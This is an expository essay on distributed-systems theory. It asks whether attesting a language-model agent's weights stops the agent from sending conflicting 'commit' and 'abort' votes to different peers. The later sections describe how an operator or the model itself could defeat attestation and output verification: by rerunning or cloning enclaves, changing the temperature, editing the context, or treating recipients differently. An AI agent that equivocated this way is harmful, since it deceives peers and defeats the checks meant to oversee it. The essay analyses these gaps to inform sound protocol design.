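# Whether an attested language-model agent can still send conflicting messages to different peers

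## Conflicting messages, attestation and how a language model picks its words

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model takes in messages and the results of earlier actions, and the program carries out what the model writes. When agents with different owners have to settle on one decision, they exchange messages under a protocol, a set of rules for who sends what and when. Computer scientists have studied such protocols since about 1980, mostly for ordinary servers. One particularly troublesome failure is equivocation, in which a participant sends different messages to different recipients where the protocol requires the same message. Attestation is a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which code and data a protected environment has loaded. It looks like a possible remedy for equivocation because it lets each agent check which model and program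 its peers run.

Suppose three companies let agents A, B and C close a purchase. B controls the goods and C controls the payment. A acts for the broker and must send both the same word, "commit" if the deal goes ahead and "abort" if it does not. Everyone knows which model A is supposed to run, and the hardware has attested its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. A sends "commit" to B and "abort" to C. B and C each check the attestation that came with their message and find it valid. B releases the goods and C withholds the payment, although nobody has forged a signature or skipped a check.

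*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected computing for AI agents, describes Omega, one of the systems engineers have proposed for agents to check each other in this way. In Omega, an agent's messages to its peers include a cryptographic commitment to its full software configuration, so peers can verify a collaborator before they admit it to shared work. A would pass this check with both B and C. Whether the check should have prevented the conflict depends on what the signature covers and how a model uses its weights to produce words.

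### Byzantine faults

The mildest failure in the theory is a crash, in which a participant stops and sends nothing more. The most general is a Byzantine fault. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) defines a Byzantine process as one that may deviate arbitrarily from the protocol it implements. Whatever the cause, such as malice or a software bug, the other participants have to be safe against any messages they receive.

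The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. In the first case, the loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that he was ordered to retreat. In the second case, the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order. In both cases, Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. He must obey a loyal commander, so he has to attack in the first case, and because he cannot tell the cases apart, he also attacks in the second. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 retreats in the second case, so the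 two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

If a traitorous commander sends nothing, the lieutenants can fall back on a default order, which Lamport and his co-authors set as retreat. If he sends everyone the same bad order, they may all be wrong, but they still act alike. Conflicting orders threaten the property the protocol exists to secure, which is that the loyal participants act alike. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already found that a processor sending inconsistent information can defeat any traditional three-processor algorithm. People generally assumed at the time that three processors could cope with one faulty member. Clement and colleagues credit the later term "equivocation" for this kind of lying to Chun and co-authors, who counted it among the most disruptive things a Byzantine process can do.

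Equivocation is narrower than dishonesty. Under Clement and colleagues' definition, a sender equivocates only if it sends different messages when it was supposed to send the same one. If A gives B and C the same false price, it has misled them without equivocating. Nor does A equivocate if the protocol tells it to send B a packing list and C an invoice. Free text creates a problem that servers do not have, because two differently worded sentences can carry the same decision. Fixed words such as "commit" and "abort" avoid this problem.

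### What an attestation signature covers

Attestation starts from an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment whose contents the operator cannot read or alter if the hardware isolation works. The operator is the party that runs the machine hosting the agent and supplies the agent's inputs. For an agent that signs its own messages, attestation works as follows.

1. The platform loads the program into the enclave and computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the exact image. A hash is a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second image with the same one.
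2. The weights need a hash as well, and the program can compute it. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, hash them once, at startup.
3. The program generates a pair of keys inside the enclave. The private key, which makes signatures, never leaves. The public key, which checks them, goes out to the world.
4. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement, the public key and a nonce, a fresh random number chosen by whoever asked for the document. The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old document.
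5. From then on the program signs each output with its private key. A recipient traces the hardware's signature back to the manufacturer, compares the measurement with the value it expects, and checks the output against the public key in the document.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), a design for letting regulators inspect AI agents, uses an enclave-generated key in this way. Other designs request a new hardware document for every answer instead of using an extra key. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts a hash of the input and the response into each document, so the hardware's own signature covers both.

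In either design, a valid signature lets the recipient draw the fairly strong conclusion that a genuine enclave loaded this program and that the program produced this text. If the record includes the weights' hash, the recipient also knows which model was running, and if it includes the input's hash, which input the text answered. The operator cannot type "abort" by hand and pass it off as the model's output. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the underlying guarantee, called execution integrity, which means that an adversary has only a negligible chance of getting someone to accept an output that differs from what the loaded program yields on its input. The definition lets the adversary choose the inputs and run the program as often as it likes. The guarantee still holds because it applies to each run separately.

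The signature therefore does not show that the program is harmless; in the words of Xie and colleagues, "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". It also does not show that the inputs were true or complete, or what other messages the enclave has signed. When B verifies "commit", B cannot tell from the document whether the same enclave has signed "abort" for someone else.

The standards were not designed to close that last gap, and they do not treat it as a defect. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference document on attestation, compares one common arrangement to a passport, because the attested party obtains a result once and may present it to any number of others. It is normal for two peers to hold valid evidence about A. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, the specification for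 Amazon's Nitro enclaves, lists the measurements and a timestamp among the standard contents of an attestation document. An optional field holds up to 1,024 bytes of data chosen by the customer, enough for several hashes and a counter. AWS leaves it to the services that rely on attestation to define a protocol that provides the guarantees they want.

Recent designs for language models include in such records much, but not all, of what shapes the text. The inference record in *KNOX* covers the weights, the input and the output. Duddu and He bind the model, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the inputs and the output. Neither design lists the random seed. That is reasonable for their purposes, which are showing a regulator what an agent did and showing data owners how a model handled their data, but the omission matters more when two peers need to know that they received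 the only answer. Sokolov (2026) writes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that binding an outcome to an attested platform shows that the two belong together, but does not establish whether the outcome is "the unique output of this model on that input". Sokolov argues that the stronger property would also require the attested state to include the decoding parameters and the state of the random-number generator when the text began.

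### Text as a function of weights, transcript and seed

A fixed model on a fixed input can give more than one output because generation has two stages, a calculation and a draw. The calculation starts from the transcript, which is everything the model has read and written so far, including the system prompt, peer messages, tool results and memory. From the transcript and the weights the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. Write zᵢ for the score of token i. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

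pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. For example, if the vocabulary is "rain", "snow" and "fog", with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5, the probability of "rain" rises to about 0.87. Many systems then discard unlikely tokens, for instance by keeping only the k highest-scoring ones.

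The usual textbook method for drawing a token is inverse cumulative probability. The sampler takes a number u between 0 and 1, adds up the probabilities in a fixed order, and returns the first token at which the running total exceeds u. In the example at T = 1, the running totals are 0.67, 0.91 and 1, so u = 0.40 gives "rain", u = 0.80 gives "snow" and u = 0.95 gives "fog". The program appends the token to the transcript and repeats the procedure until a stopping rule ends the text.

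The numbers u look random but come from a seed, the number from which the program derives all random choices in sampling a text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler that hashes the seed together with the token's position and derives u from the result, so the same seed and position always yield the same u. Some serving software, including the widely used vLLM, instead uses the Gumbel-max method, which adds seed-derived noise to each token's score and picks the token with the largest sum. This method gives every token the same probability and depends on the seed in the same way.

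Once the seed counts as an input, no chance remains in the procedure. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, makes this move for a single token: with the random number moved outside, sampling is a deterministic function of the distribution and that number. Applied token by token, it gives the whole text as

y = F(W, x, r)

where W stands for the weights, x for the transcript at the moment generation starts, r for the seed and y for the resulting text. This is an idealisation, since rounding differences between machines, and even between runs on one machine, can shift the scores slightly and now and then change a token.

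F contains the serving code and the decoding policy (the temperature, token filters and stopping rule). Treating F as one function assumes that the measured program fixes these settings. If the operator can instead pass a new temperature with each request, F changes from call to call. In the example above, u = 0.80 gives "snow" at T = 1 and "rain" at T = 0.5, with the same weights, transcript and seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to check a provider's outputs, therefore counts numerical precision, temperature and filters as part of the specification, along with the weights and the seed. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) likewise lists the sampler configuration separately in a proposed attestation, alongside the weights and the serving code.

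If attestation has fixed W and the decoding policy, two arguments of the function can still vary, the transcript x and the seed r. The enclave measures its program and weights when they load, before any peer has written anything, and everything that enters x afterwards comes through the operator's machine. According to *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), implementations take the seed from the time of execution, the processor's clock, a value written into the source code, or some other program. Of these, the enclave measures only the value in the source code at loading. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the highest-scoring token, so its output no longer depends on r but still depends on x.

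A's two messages then look like this:

y_B = F(W, x_B, r_B) = "commit"

y_C = F(W, x_C, r_C) = "abort"

The same W must produce the same text from the same transcript and seed, but it can produce conflicting texts if either the transcript or the seed differs. Softmax never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, so some value of u will select even an unlikely token unless a filter removes it. A's two messages can therefore both be authentic outputs of the attested model and carry correct signatures.

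Adding the transcript x and the seed r to each signature would not by itself stop A from sending "commit" to B and "abort" to C. Each recipient could recompute its own message from the signed transcript and seed and find it correct. To rule out the conflict, A must use the transcript and seed that the protocol prescribes for this decision, these must be the same for every recipient, and the enclave must refuse to sign a second, different message for the decision. Attesting the weights does not enforce any of these requirements by itself.

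## What non-equivocation means formally and how many faults it lets a group tolerate

The requirement that A's enclave refuse to sign a second, different message for the same decision has a standard formal statement. Clement and colleagues write validₚ(k, m) when process p generated message m under the key k and k validates m. The key is only a natural number. It marks a slot, a numbered position in the protocol for which a sender may issue one message only. Non-equivocation is the guarantee that

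validₚ(k, m) ∧ validₚ(k, m′) ⇒ m = m′

In words, if two messages from p both pass the check for slot k, they are the same message.

Under non-equivocation, each slot number can have only one valid message from A. Once A's "commit" validates for slot 12, no "abort" from A will validate for that slot, whoever receives it. An ordinary signature does not give this guarantee, since A can validly sign both.

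*On the Subject of Non-Equivocation*, a study of networks with a known limit on message delay, notes that the term's meaning varies subtly in the literature and proposes a strong and a weak version. A product that advertises non-equivocation may therefore offer less than the implication above.

### Equivocation and evasion

Non-equivocation limits A to one message per slot, but that message can still be one A was not entitled to send. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks*, call this evasion, and they define both faults through the sender's history. They assume that each message m belongs to exactly one valid history, meaning the steps at the end of which a correct sender would send m. (A protocol can arrange this, at some cost, by writing the history into the message.) The messages that the sender receives along the way are the justification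 of m. Then:

- p equivocates if it sends m and m′ and neither message's history is the opening part of the other's.
- p commits an evasion fault if it sends m before it has received every message in the justification of m.

Suppose the purchase protocol lets A send "commit" only after both B and C have reported "ready", but A sends "commit" to both before C has reported. B and C receive the same message, so A has evaded but not equivocated. Now suppose both have reported "ready" and the protocol leaves the final choice to A, which sends "commit" to B and "abort" to C. A has equivocated without evading, because the protocol allowed either message on its own and A had received everything it needed to send either one.

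The definition of equivocation here is slightly broader than the one in Clement and colleagues' paper, because the two messages need not share a slot. Suppose A's message to B in slot 4 is based on a history in which C reported "ready", and its message to C in slot 5 is based on one in which C never did. The histories fork, so A has equivocated. A device that only enforces one message per slot would allow both messages.

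The two faults need different remedies. A trusted counter is a protected component that signs at most one message for each number, so it stops the "commit" and "abort" pair in slot 12. It would still sign the premature "commit", because it has no information about what A had received. Civit and colleagues also point out that two conflicting signed messages are evidence in themselves, while an evasive message looks normal to anyone who does not know what the sender had received.

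### Why neither safeguard is enough alone

Clement and colleagues consider n participants, at most f of them faulty, in an asynchronous network, where messages between correct participants eventually arrive but there is no limit on how long they take. The task is reliable broadcast, in which one participant sends a message and the others "deliver" it, meaning that they accept it as final. If the sender is correct, it delivers its own message. If one correct participant delivers a message, all correct participants eventually do, and no two of them deliver different messages. Consensus is at least as hard as reliable broadcast, so a lower bound for reliable broadcast also applies to consensus.

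To tolerate f faults, reliable broadcast needs f+1 participants if they can only crash and 3f+1 if they can be Byzantine. In *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012) attribute the higher requirement for Byzantine agreement to equivocation. They show that any n above 2f is enough with a global broadcast channel, which prevents a faulty member from telling different members different things. This suggested that hardware which stops equivocation would by itself reduce the requirement to 2f+1, and designers had already built systems with trusted logs and trusted counters that worked with 2f+1 replicas.

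Clement and colleagues show that those systems also relied on transferable authentication for part of their success. It lets a recipient pass on a signed message, and every correct third party will judge it the same way. Digital signatures have this property, but lists of message authentication codes do not, because the sender computes a separate tag for each recipient from a secret the two share. Recipient B can check its own tag but cannot show recipient C that the tag is valid.

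Signatures without non-equivocation are not enough to achieve reliable broadcast with only n = 3f participants. If some protocol did achieve it, we could split the participants into groups A, B and C of f members each, with the sender in A, and derive a contradiction from three runs of the protocol.

1. Everyone in B crashes at the start, and the sender broadcasts "abort". Only f participants have failed, so the protocol has to cope. A and C deliver "abort" by some time t, without a word from B.
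2. Everyone in C crashes at the start, and the sender broadcasts "commit". By the same reasoning A and B deliver "commit" by some time t′.
3. B and C are correct and A is faulty. A treats C exactly as in run 1 and B exactly as in run 2. The network happens to hold up all messages between B and C until both t and t′ have passed.

The members of C cannot distinguish run 3 from run 1, because in both they get the same messages from A and none from B. They therefore deliver "abort". The members of B likewise cannot distinguish run 3 from run 2, so they deliver "commit". Correct participants have delivered different messages, so no such protocol exists.

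Signatures made no difference, because A signed both messages with its own key. B and C would discover the fraud by comparing the messages they received, but they cannot insist on doing so before acting, because in runs 1 and 2 the other group really had crashed and they would have waited forever. With f = 1, each group is a single agent, and run 3 is the purchase in which B releases the goods and C withholds the payment.

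The proof for non-equivocation without transferable authentication uses the same groups, but the faulty group is now B. In the first run, everyone is correct and the sender broadcasts "commit". A and B deliver it quickly, but the network cuts C off from A, so C hears only from B. C must eventually deliver "commit" based on B's messages alone, because it cannot rule out that A crashed after B delivered, in which case C would have to deliver the same message as B. In the last run, the sender broadcasts "abort", but B is faulty and sends C the same messages as in the first run. C cannot distinguish the two runs, so it delivers "commit", while the correct sender delivers "abort".

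No member of B has sent conflicting messages, but B falsely claims to have received "commit" from the sender. If the sender's messages had carried transferable signatures, B would have had to produce the sender's signature on "commit", and none exists. In Civit and colleagues' terms, B's fault is evasion, since its messages presuppose a "commit" that it never received. Both safeguards are needed because a faulty group can split the correct participants through either equivocation or evasion, and each safeguard blocks only one of these faults.

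### From ten participants to seven

With both safeguards in place, Clement and colleagues can convert any protocol that tolerates f crashes into one that tolerates f Byzantine faults. The converted protocol needs no extra participants or messages, but each message is much longer because it carries the signed inputs that led to it, which let recipients replay the sender's steps. Agreement then takes 2f+1 participants. To tolerate three faulty members, a group needs seven participants with the two safeguards and ten without them.

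Tolerating three faults takes ten members without non-equivocation and seven with it, and the difference comes from how quorums overlap. Many protocols let a participant act once it has matching votes from a quorum, a fixed number of members. The quorum cannot exceed n − f, since f members may never answer. With ten members the quorum is seven, and any two quorums share at least 7 + 7 − 10 = 4 members. At most three of those are faulty, so at least one is correct, and a correct member does not vote for two different things. With seven members the quorum is four, and two quorums may share only one member. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2021) observe in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* that this member may be Byzantine. The two quorums could then support conflicting decisions unless that member is unable to vote both ways.

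The smaller group size depends on an assumption about hardware. According to *uBFT* (2022), a design for very fast replication, a group of 2f+1 works only if part of the system, the trusted computing base, fails only by crashing. The rest of each participant can be malicious in any way. The trusted part need not contain the whole agent. A counter and a signing key can be enough, and a small part is easier to get right.

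Giving trusted components to only some members of a group may not let it tolerate more faults. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) proves that a protocol cannot guarantee both safety and progress with f faults unless it has at least 3f+1 participants or at least 2f+1 participants with trusted components. For f = 3, nine agents are too few if only six have counters. Adding a counter to a seventh agent would be enough, as would adding a tenth agent without one. This seems likely to matter for agents with different owners, since one owner's choice of machine can change how many faults the whole group can tolerate.

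### Weak agreement, strong agreement and slow networks

The saving from ten to seven applies to weak agreement, in which all correct participants settle on one value but that value may have come from a faulty participant. Strong agreement also requires the value to be a correct participant's input. Ben-David and Nayak (2021) explain in *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* that non-equivocation and transferable signatures together allow weak agreement with any minority of faulty participants. Strong agreement still needs n > 3f unless the network is synchronous, meaning that every message arrives within a known time. In a synchronous network with signatures, n > 2f is enough.

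When seven agents vote on a purchase and three are faulty, the four correct agents may all want to abort while the faulty ones all propose "commit". Weak agreement still allows the whole group to commit, provided it does so unanimously. Checking for conflicting messages won't catch the faulty agents, because they said "commit" to everybody. Each agent can wait for only four proposals, and three of those may come from faulty agents. With ten agents, three of them faulty, each could wait for seven proposals. If there are only two options, at least four of the seven must support the same one, and at least one of those four must come from a correct agent.

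Better hardware cannot remove this limit. Ben-David and Nayak note that strong agreement needs more than 3f participants even when faulty members only crash. Non-equivocation with signatures at best makes Byzantine members as harmless as crashed ones, so it cannot lower a bound that already holds for crashes. A group of companies that cares which proposal wins, and not only that everyone accepts the same one, should probably not assume that 2f+1 participants are enough.

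A slow network can keep even honest agents from hearing each other. Ben-David and Nayak compare trusted counters and logs with shared memory, in which each participant has a register that only it can write and everyone can read. If two correct participants each write a message and then read the other's register, whoever writes second must see what the first one wrote. *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (2019) uses such registers and signatures to achieve weak agreement with 2f+1 participants. Trusted counters do not guarantee that either participant sees the other's message. Suppose seven honest agents, X, Y, Z and four others, run a protocol built for three faults. The network delays everything X sends and everything Y and Z send outside their pair. X hears from the four others and moves on to the next round, since Y and Z may have crashed. Y and Z move on because X may have crashed. The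 four others have heard from only four members, including themselves, but they cannot wait for more because the other three may have crashed. X and Y have both sent their messages correctly, and neither has heard from the other.

Ben-David and Nayak prove that counters cannot prevent this when f is greater than 1 and the group has more than 2f members. For non-equivocation, they treat Intel's SGX enclaves and ARM's TrustZone as similar to trusted logs and counters. An enclave can therefore guarantee that an agent's message, if it arrives, is the only one for its slot, but not that it arrives in time to influence anyone.

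### Protocols that toss coins

Randomness makes it harder to convert protocols that tolerate crash faults into ones that tolerate Byzantine faults. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network if even one participant may crash. Protocols that reach agreement in such networks therefore use random coin tosses. But Clement and colleagues model a participant as an automaton whose next state and outgoing messages depend only on its current state and the message it has just received. If a coin toss also affects them, a recipient that replays an honest sender's inputs may get a different result than the sender did. If senders can report their own tosses, a dishonest sender can choose whichever result suits it.

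Ben-David, Chan and Shi (2022), in *Revisiting the Power of Non-Equivocation in Distributed Protocols*, found the earlier general conversions incomplete. They gave one that has only polynomial overhead and also keeps participants' secrets. The original version makes secrecy difficult because it attaches to each message the inputs its sender has received, which companies bargaining with each other would be unlikely to accept.

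*Not eXactly Byzantine* (Leinweber and Hartenstein, 2025) presents a more practical protocol, NxBFT, which runs asynchronously with n > 2f. It keeps the coin inside the enclave, together with the signing counter, and all replicas draw the same result from a pseudorandom number generator. To obtain a toss, a replica must show its enclave enough signatures from its peers to prove that the protocol has advanced far enough. This prevents the replica from seeing the result early and adapting its messages to it.

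A language-model agent that samples its words from a seed is a coin-tossing participant in this sense.

### Whether the smaller group is worth having

Researchers disagree about whether to use 2f+1 replicas even where that number is safe. The argument concerns replication, in which several machines run copies of one service and have to execute the same requests in the same order. In *Dissecting BFT Consensus* (2023), Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues accept that trusted components are useful but think designers should keep 3f+1 replicas and use the components for speed, rather than to reduce the number of replicas. Bessani, Correia and colleagues answered them point by point in *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023). Both teams have their own designs to defend. Gupta and colleagues propose a family of protocols called FlexiTrust, and Bessani's team includes designers of several of the 2f+1 protocols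 that Gupta's team criticizes.

The complaint about responsiveness is that a client can be left waiting even after its request succeeds. With seven replicas and f = 3, a faulty leader and two other faulty replicas can pass a client's request to one honest replica, R, and send nothing to the other three honest replicas. The three faulty replicas and R form a quorum of four, so the request succeeds. The faulty replicas then send the client no reply. The client needs four matching replies, because three could all come from faulty replicas, but it receives only R's. The three honest replicas that never received the request try to replace the leader, but that takes four votes, and R does not vote with them because the request succeeded at R. If the network also delays R's messages to those three, the client may be stuck until the next checkpoint, the periodic exchange in which replicas bring each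 other up to date.

Bessani and colleagues concede that this can happen. They argue that trusted components are not the cause, because the same problem affects some conventional protocols with 3f+1 replicas whenever a client has to wait for replies from n − f of them. They propose that each replica that reaches a decision forward it to the others, with proof. This seems to add little overhead in small groups. With batches of 500 requests, by their figures it adds 2% more messages for f = 10 and 5% for f = 30. For 256-byte transactions, it adds 10% more bandwidth at f = 10 and 89% at f = 30, although they describe ways to reduce this.

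Gupta and colleagues observe that a counter only goes up, so a replica that receives and certifies request 8 before request 7 cannot certify request 7 afterwards. They conclude that these protocols have to handle requests one after another, which limits throughput. In their experiments, with 97 replicas and up to 80,000 clients, FlexiTrust protocols reached up to 185% more throughput than the trusted-component protocols they were designed to improve on.

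Bessani and colleagues reply that the restriction comes from keeping the component simple. Replicas can overlap the phases of successive requests, use a separate counter for each phase, or divide the requests into partitions that each have their own trusted component. They also think the speed comparison is an artefact of the implementation. With 3f+1 replicas, the leader must send f more proposals, which takes almost 50% more bandwidth for large f, and they suspect that the experiments never loaded the network enough to reveal this.

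Leinweber and Hartenstein agree with the reply on parallelism and support their position with a running system, NxBFT. With 40 replicas, it handled 178,000 operations per second within a data centre and 20,000 in a worldwide deployment. It had higher throughput than two other trusted-component protocols in every setting they tried, though with longer delays. They did not set out to compare it with protocols without trusted hardware, so we can't tell from the result whether seven replicas with enclaves outperform ten without.

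NxBFT also assumes that operators do not attack their own enclaves or tamper with the application, which may not hold for agents with competing owners. Because it assumes the application is intact, a client can accept a single reply and so rarely gets stuck as in the previous example. An enclave loses its internal state when it crashes, and before it can rejoin, the others have to agree on which messages it had already sent. In an asynchronous network, no replica can be sure that it has seen the same messages as its peers, so recovery has to wait for a period in which messages arrive on time.

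For a handful of language-model agents, the throughput half of this dispute probably matters little. Gupta and colleagues say that hardware counters that resist resetting are too slow because each access takes tens of milliseconds, but a model commonly needs seconds to write its reply. A payment that hangs because three agents have stopped answering is still a problem, however fast the system is.

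### The cost of miscounting

The 2f+1 arithmetic assumes that the non-equivocation guarantee holds for the agents in the group. Gupta and colleagues show what happens in MinBFT, a well-known 2f+1 protocol, if a leader can reset its counter. The leader obtains a genuine certificate for one request at position 1, resets the counter, and obtains another for a different request at the same position. Honest replicas then execute different requests as number 1, so one malicious replica that can equivocate again is enough to break safety.

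An agent with attested weights but no counter can do the same without resetting anything. Suppose seven companies check each other's attestations, conclude that none of the agents can equivocate, and adopt a protocol with quorums of four, believing it will tolerate three faults. Six agents are honest. The seventh, which leads the round, sends "commit" to three of them and "abort" to the other three while the network between the two halves is slow. Each half reaches a quorum by counting its own three votes and the leader's, so one half commits and the other aborts.

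Without non-equivocation, seven agents could have tolerated two faulty members (3 × 2 + 1 = 7) by using a protocol that waits for five votes. The companies instead run a protocol that a single faulty agent can break, because they believe the attestations guarantee that agents can't send conflicting messages.

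## How an agent with fixed weights produces conflicting messages

A leader can split a group of seven if two runs of its model produce opposite votes because the transcript or the seed differs. It doesn't need to forge a signature or alter the model's weights. The split can happen by accident, because the operator arranges it, or because the model treats its peers differently.

Suppose A has to vote in slot 12 of the purchase. Given the transcript so far, its model outputs "commit" with probability 0.7 and "abort" with probability 0.3. If A reasons in writing before it votes, 0.7 is the total probability of all the texts that end in "commit".

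### Chance

A programmer might write A's software so that it calls the model once for each recipient. With a fresh seed for every call, B gets "commit" and C gets "abort" with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The reverse is equally likely, so the two votes conflict with probability 0.42. For k recipients, the probability of at least one mismatch is

1 − 0.7ᵏ − 0.3ᵏ

which is about 0.75 for four recipients.

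The inverse sampler that Rinberg and colleagues describe picks the first token whose running total of probability exceeds a random number. Suppose "commit" has probability 0.7 and "abort" has 0.3. If the vocabulary lists "commit" first, the running totals are 0.7 and 1, so a random number of 0.65 gives "commit" and 0.82 gives "abort". If the vocabulary lists "abort" first, the totals are 0.3 and 1, and both numbers give "commit". The attested program therefore also has to fix the order of the tokens.

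A model that puts more probability on one vote sends conflicting votes less often, but a conflict can still be likely over many slots. If the model sends each peer "commit" with probability 0.99, two peers get different votes in about 2% of slots. Over 100 slots, the chance of at least one conflict is about 86%.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes deterministic, verifiable behaviour, which language-model agents lack. The usual categories of fault also fit these agents poorly. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) divides Byzantine agents into faulty ones, which follow the protocol but give wrong or noisy answers, and adversarial ones, which do not follow it and may, for example, send inconsistent information to different neighbours. When A draws a fresh vote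 for each peer and the votes conflict, its neighbours receive the kind of inconsistent information that this definition attributes to adversarial agents, even though A has no hostile intent and runs exactly the program its owner installed. B and C cannot tell whether the conflict came from random sampling or from an adversary.

Software can avoid these accidents by generating one vote and sending it to every peer. An operator can still get conflicting votes by running the software twice.

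### Selection by the operator

*Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) formally models what hardware like Intel's SGX provides. In the model, the machine's owner has two main operations. "Install" loads a program into a new enclave with a fresh identifier and empty memory. "Resume" runs the program on input the owner chooses, then signs the output together with the program and the enclave's identifier. The program may be probabilistic, and the owner may call "resume" any number of times.

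A's operator can exploit this by repeatedly resuming the enclave with the transcript for slot 12 until it returns a signed "commit", which he forwards to B. He then resumes it with the same transcript until it returns a signed "abort", which he forwards to C. He discards the other results, and neither peer learns of them. The signature in this model does not cover the input, but covering it would not help, because the input was the same every time.

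On average he needs 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 runs to get "commit" and 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 runs to get "abort", about 4.8 in total. If the votes do not name their recipient, he can keep whichever comes up first and wait for the other, which takes about 3.8 runs. An answer that the model gives only 1% of the time takes 100 runs on average, or about 300 if he wants to be 95% sure. At a few seconds per run this takes minutes, and he can shorten it by running several copies at once.

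In the model that Pass and colleagues define, enclave memory persists from one "resume" to the next, so a program could remember that it has voted and refuse to vote again. But the operator can install a second copy, whose memory is empty. Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2025) call this a cloning attack in *What are TEE-based Blockchains?*. They describe the case relevant here, in which the computation is randomized and an adversary starts several clones and forwards only the most favourable result. When they applied the idea to Ten, a blockchain system built on enclaves, a cloned enclave raised an adversary's chance of proposing the next batch of transactions. If each copy generates its own key at startup, B and C hold votes under different public keys, and they notice only if they compare keys or have agreed in advance which key belongs to A.

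The operator can also choose the message by changing the temperature. Suppose the program fixes the seed but accepts a temperature with each request, and the vote is a single token with "commit" listed first. At T = 1, a random number of 0.82 gives "abort". At T = 0.5, the probability of "commit" rises to about 0.84, so the same number gives "commit". The probability of "commit" can range from near 0.5 at very high temperatures to near 1 at very low ones. The operator can therefore get either vote whenever the random number is above 0.5, which is the case for half of all seeds. If he can also rerun the model, a higher temperature lets him get rare answers in fewer runs. For example, if the model chooses between two tokens, one with a 1% chance at T = 1 has about a 9% chance at T = 2, so getting it takes about 11 runs on average instead of 100.

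Checking the text against the model does not reveal the selection. A statistical test checks whether the model could plausibly have written a message, so an "abort" with a probability of 0.3 would pass. Some verification schemes instead use activation fingerprints, which are compact summaries of the model's internal state as it processes a text. A verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the results. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a match shows only that the text and the fingerprints belong together. A provider could write any text, run it through the model afterwards and obtain perfect fingerprints, even if the sampler chose none of the words.

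The operator can also send the same hand-picked answer to every peer. The peers then see no conflict, and they all agree on an answer the model would have proposed only once in a hundred runs.

### Context

Setting the temperature to zero makes reruns useless, apart from rounding differences, but the transcript still decides which vote gets the higher score.

When the scores are close, a small change to the prompt can reverse their order. Suppose the prompt ends with an instruction to write to B, and the model gives "commit" a score of 2.1 and "abort" a score of 2.0. If replacing B's name with C's raises "abort" by 0.2 and leaves "commit" unchanged, C gets the opposite vote. Because the procedure is deterministic, this happens on every run. Programmers have ordinary reasons to put the recipient's name in a prompt, so it can happen without any tampering.

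*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) provides some evidence of how far context can move a verdict. The researchers took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and paired each with a version told by the other party. They had four chatbots judge the narrator of each version as either at fault or not at fault. DeepSeek, accessed through its API, cleared both parties in 82.3% of the pairs. Some of those answers may be defensible, because the chatbots had no separate option for saying that neither side was at fault. But the researchers had chosen disputes in which the forum sided with the original poster, so a model whose verdict didn't depend on who told the story should have cleared both parties far less often.

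The figure was only 43% through DeepSeek's consumer website. Klem and Peters note that such websites can add elements such as system instructions, safety mechanisms and memory. An operator controls these parts of the context. A website may also route a question differently, so the study cannot show how much of the gap comes from the prompt alone.

An operator who wants a conflict can edit the context in several ways. He can run A once with a system prompt that favours approval and once with a prompt that favours caution. He can also omit a message. Suppose the protocol has A vote "commit" if both B and C have reported "ready", and "abort" if a report is still missing at the deadline. The operator runs A with both reports and sends the "commit" to B, then runs A without C's report and sends the "abort" to C. Both transcripts contain only genuine messages, and the second looks as if a slow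 network delivered C's report too late.

The operator may also be innocent. A model could have learned in training, by design or by accident, to tell sellers "commit" and payers "abort". A would then send conflicting votes even if it received complete and honest transcripts that differed only in the recipient's name. B and C could expose an operator who had withheld C's report by comparing transcripts. In this case, the comparison would show only the different names, and replaying each run would confirm each vote, because the attested weights produce both.

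### Equivocation without evasion

In every case so far, the attested program did produce each vote from some input. None of these cases is evasion as Civit and colleagues define it. Fresh draws, reruns and changes of temperature or system prompt do not involve peer messages, and leaving out C's report makes the "abort" vote presuppose less than A had received, not more. The pair of votes is still equivocation, because no correct run of the purchase protocol produces both.

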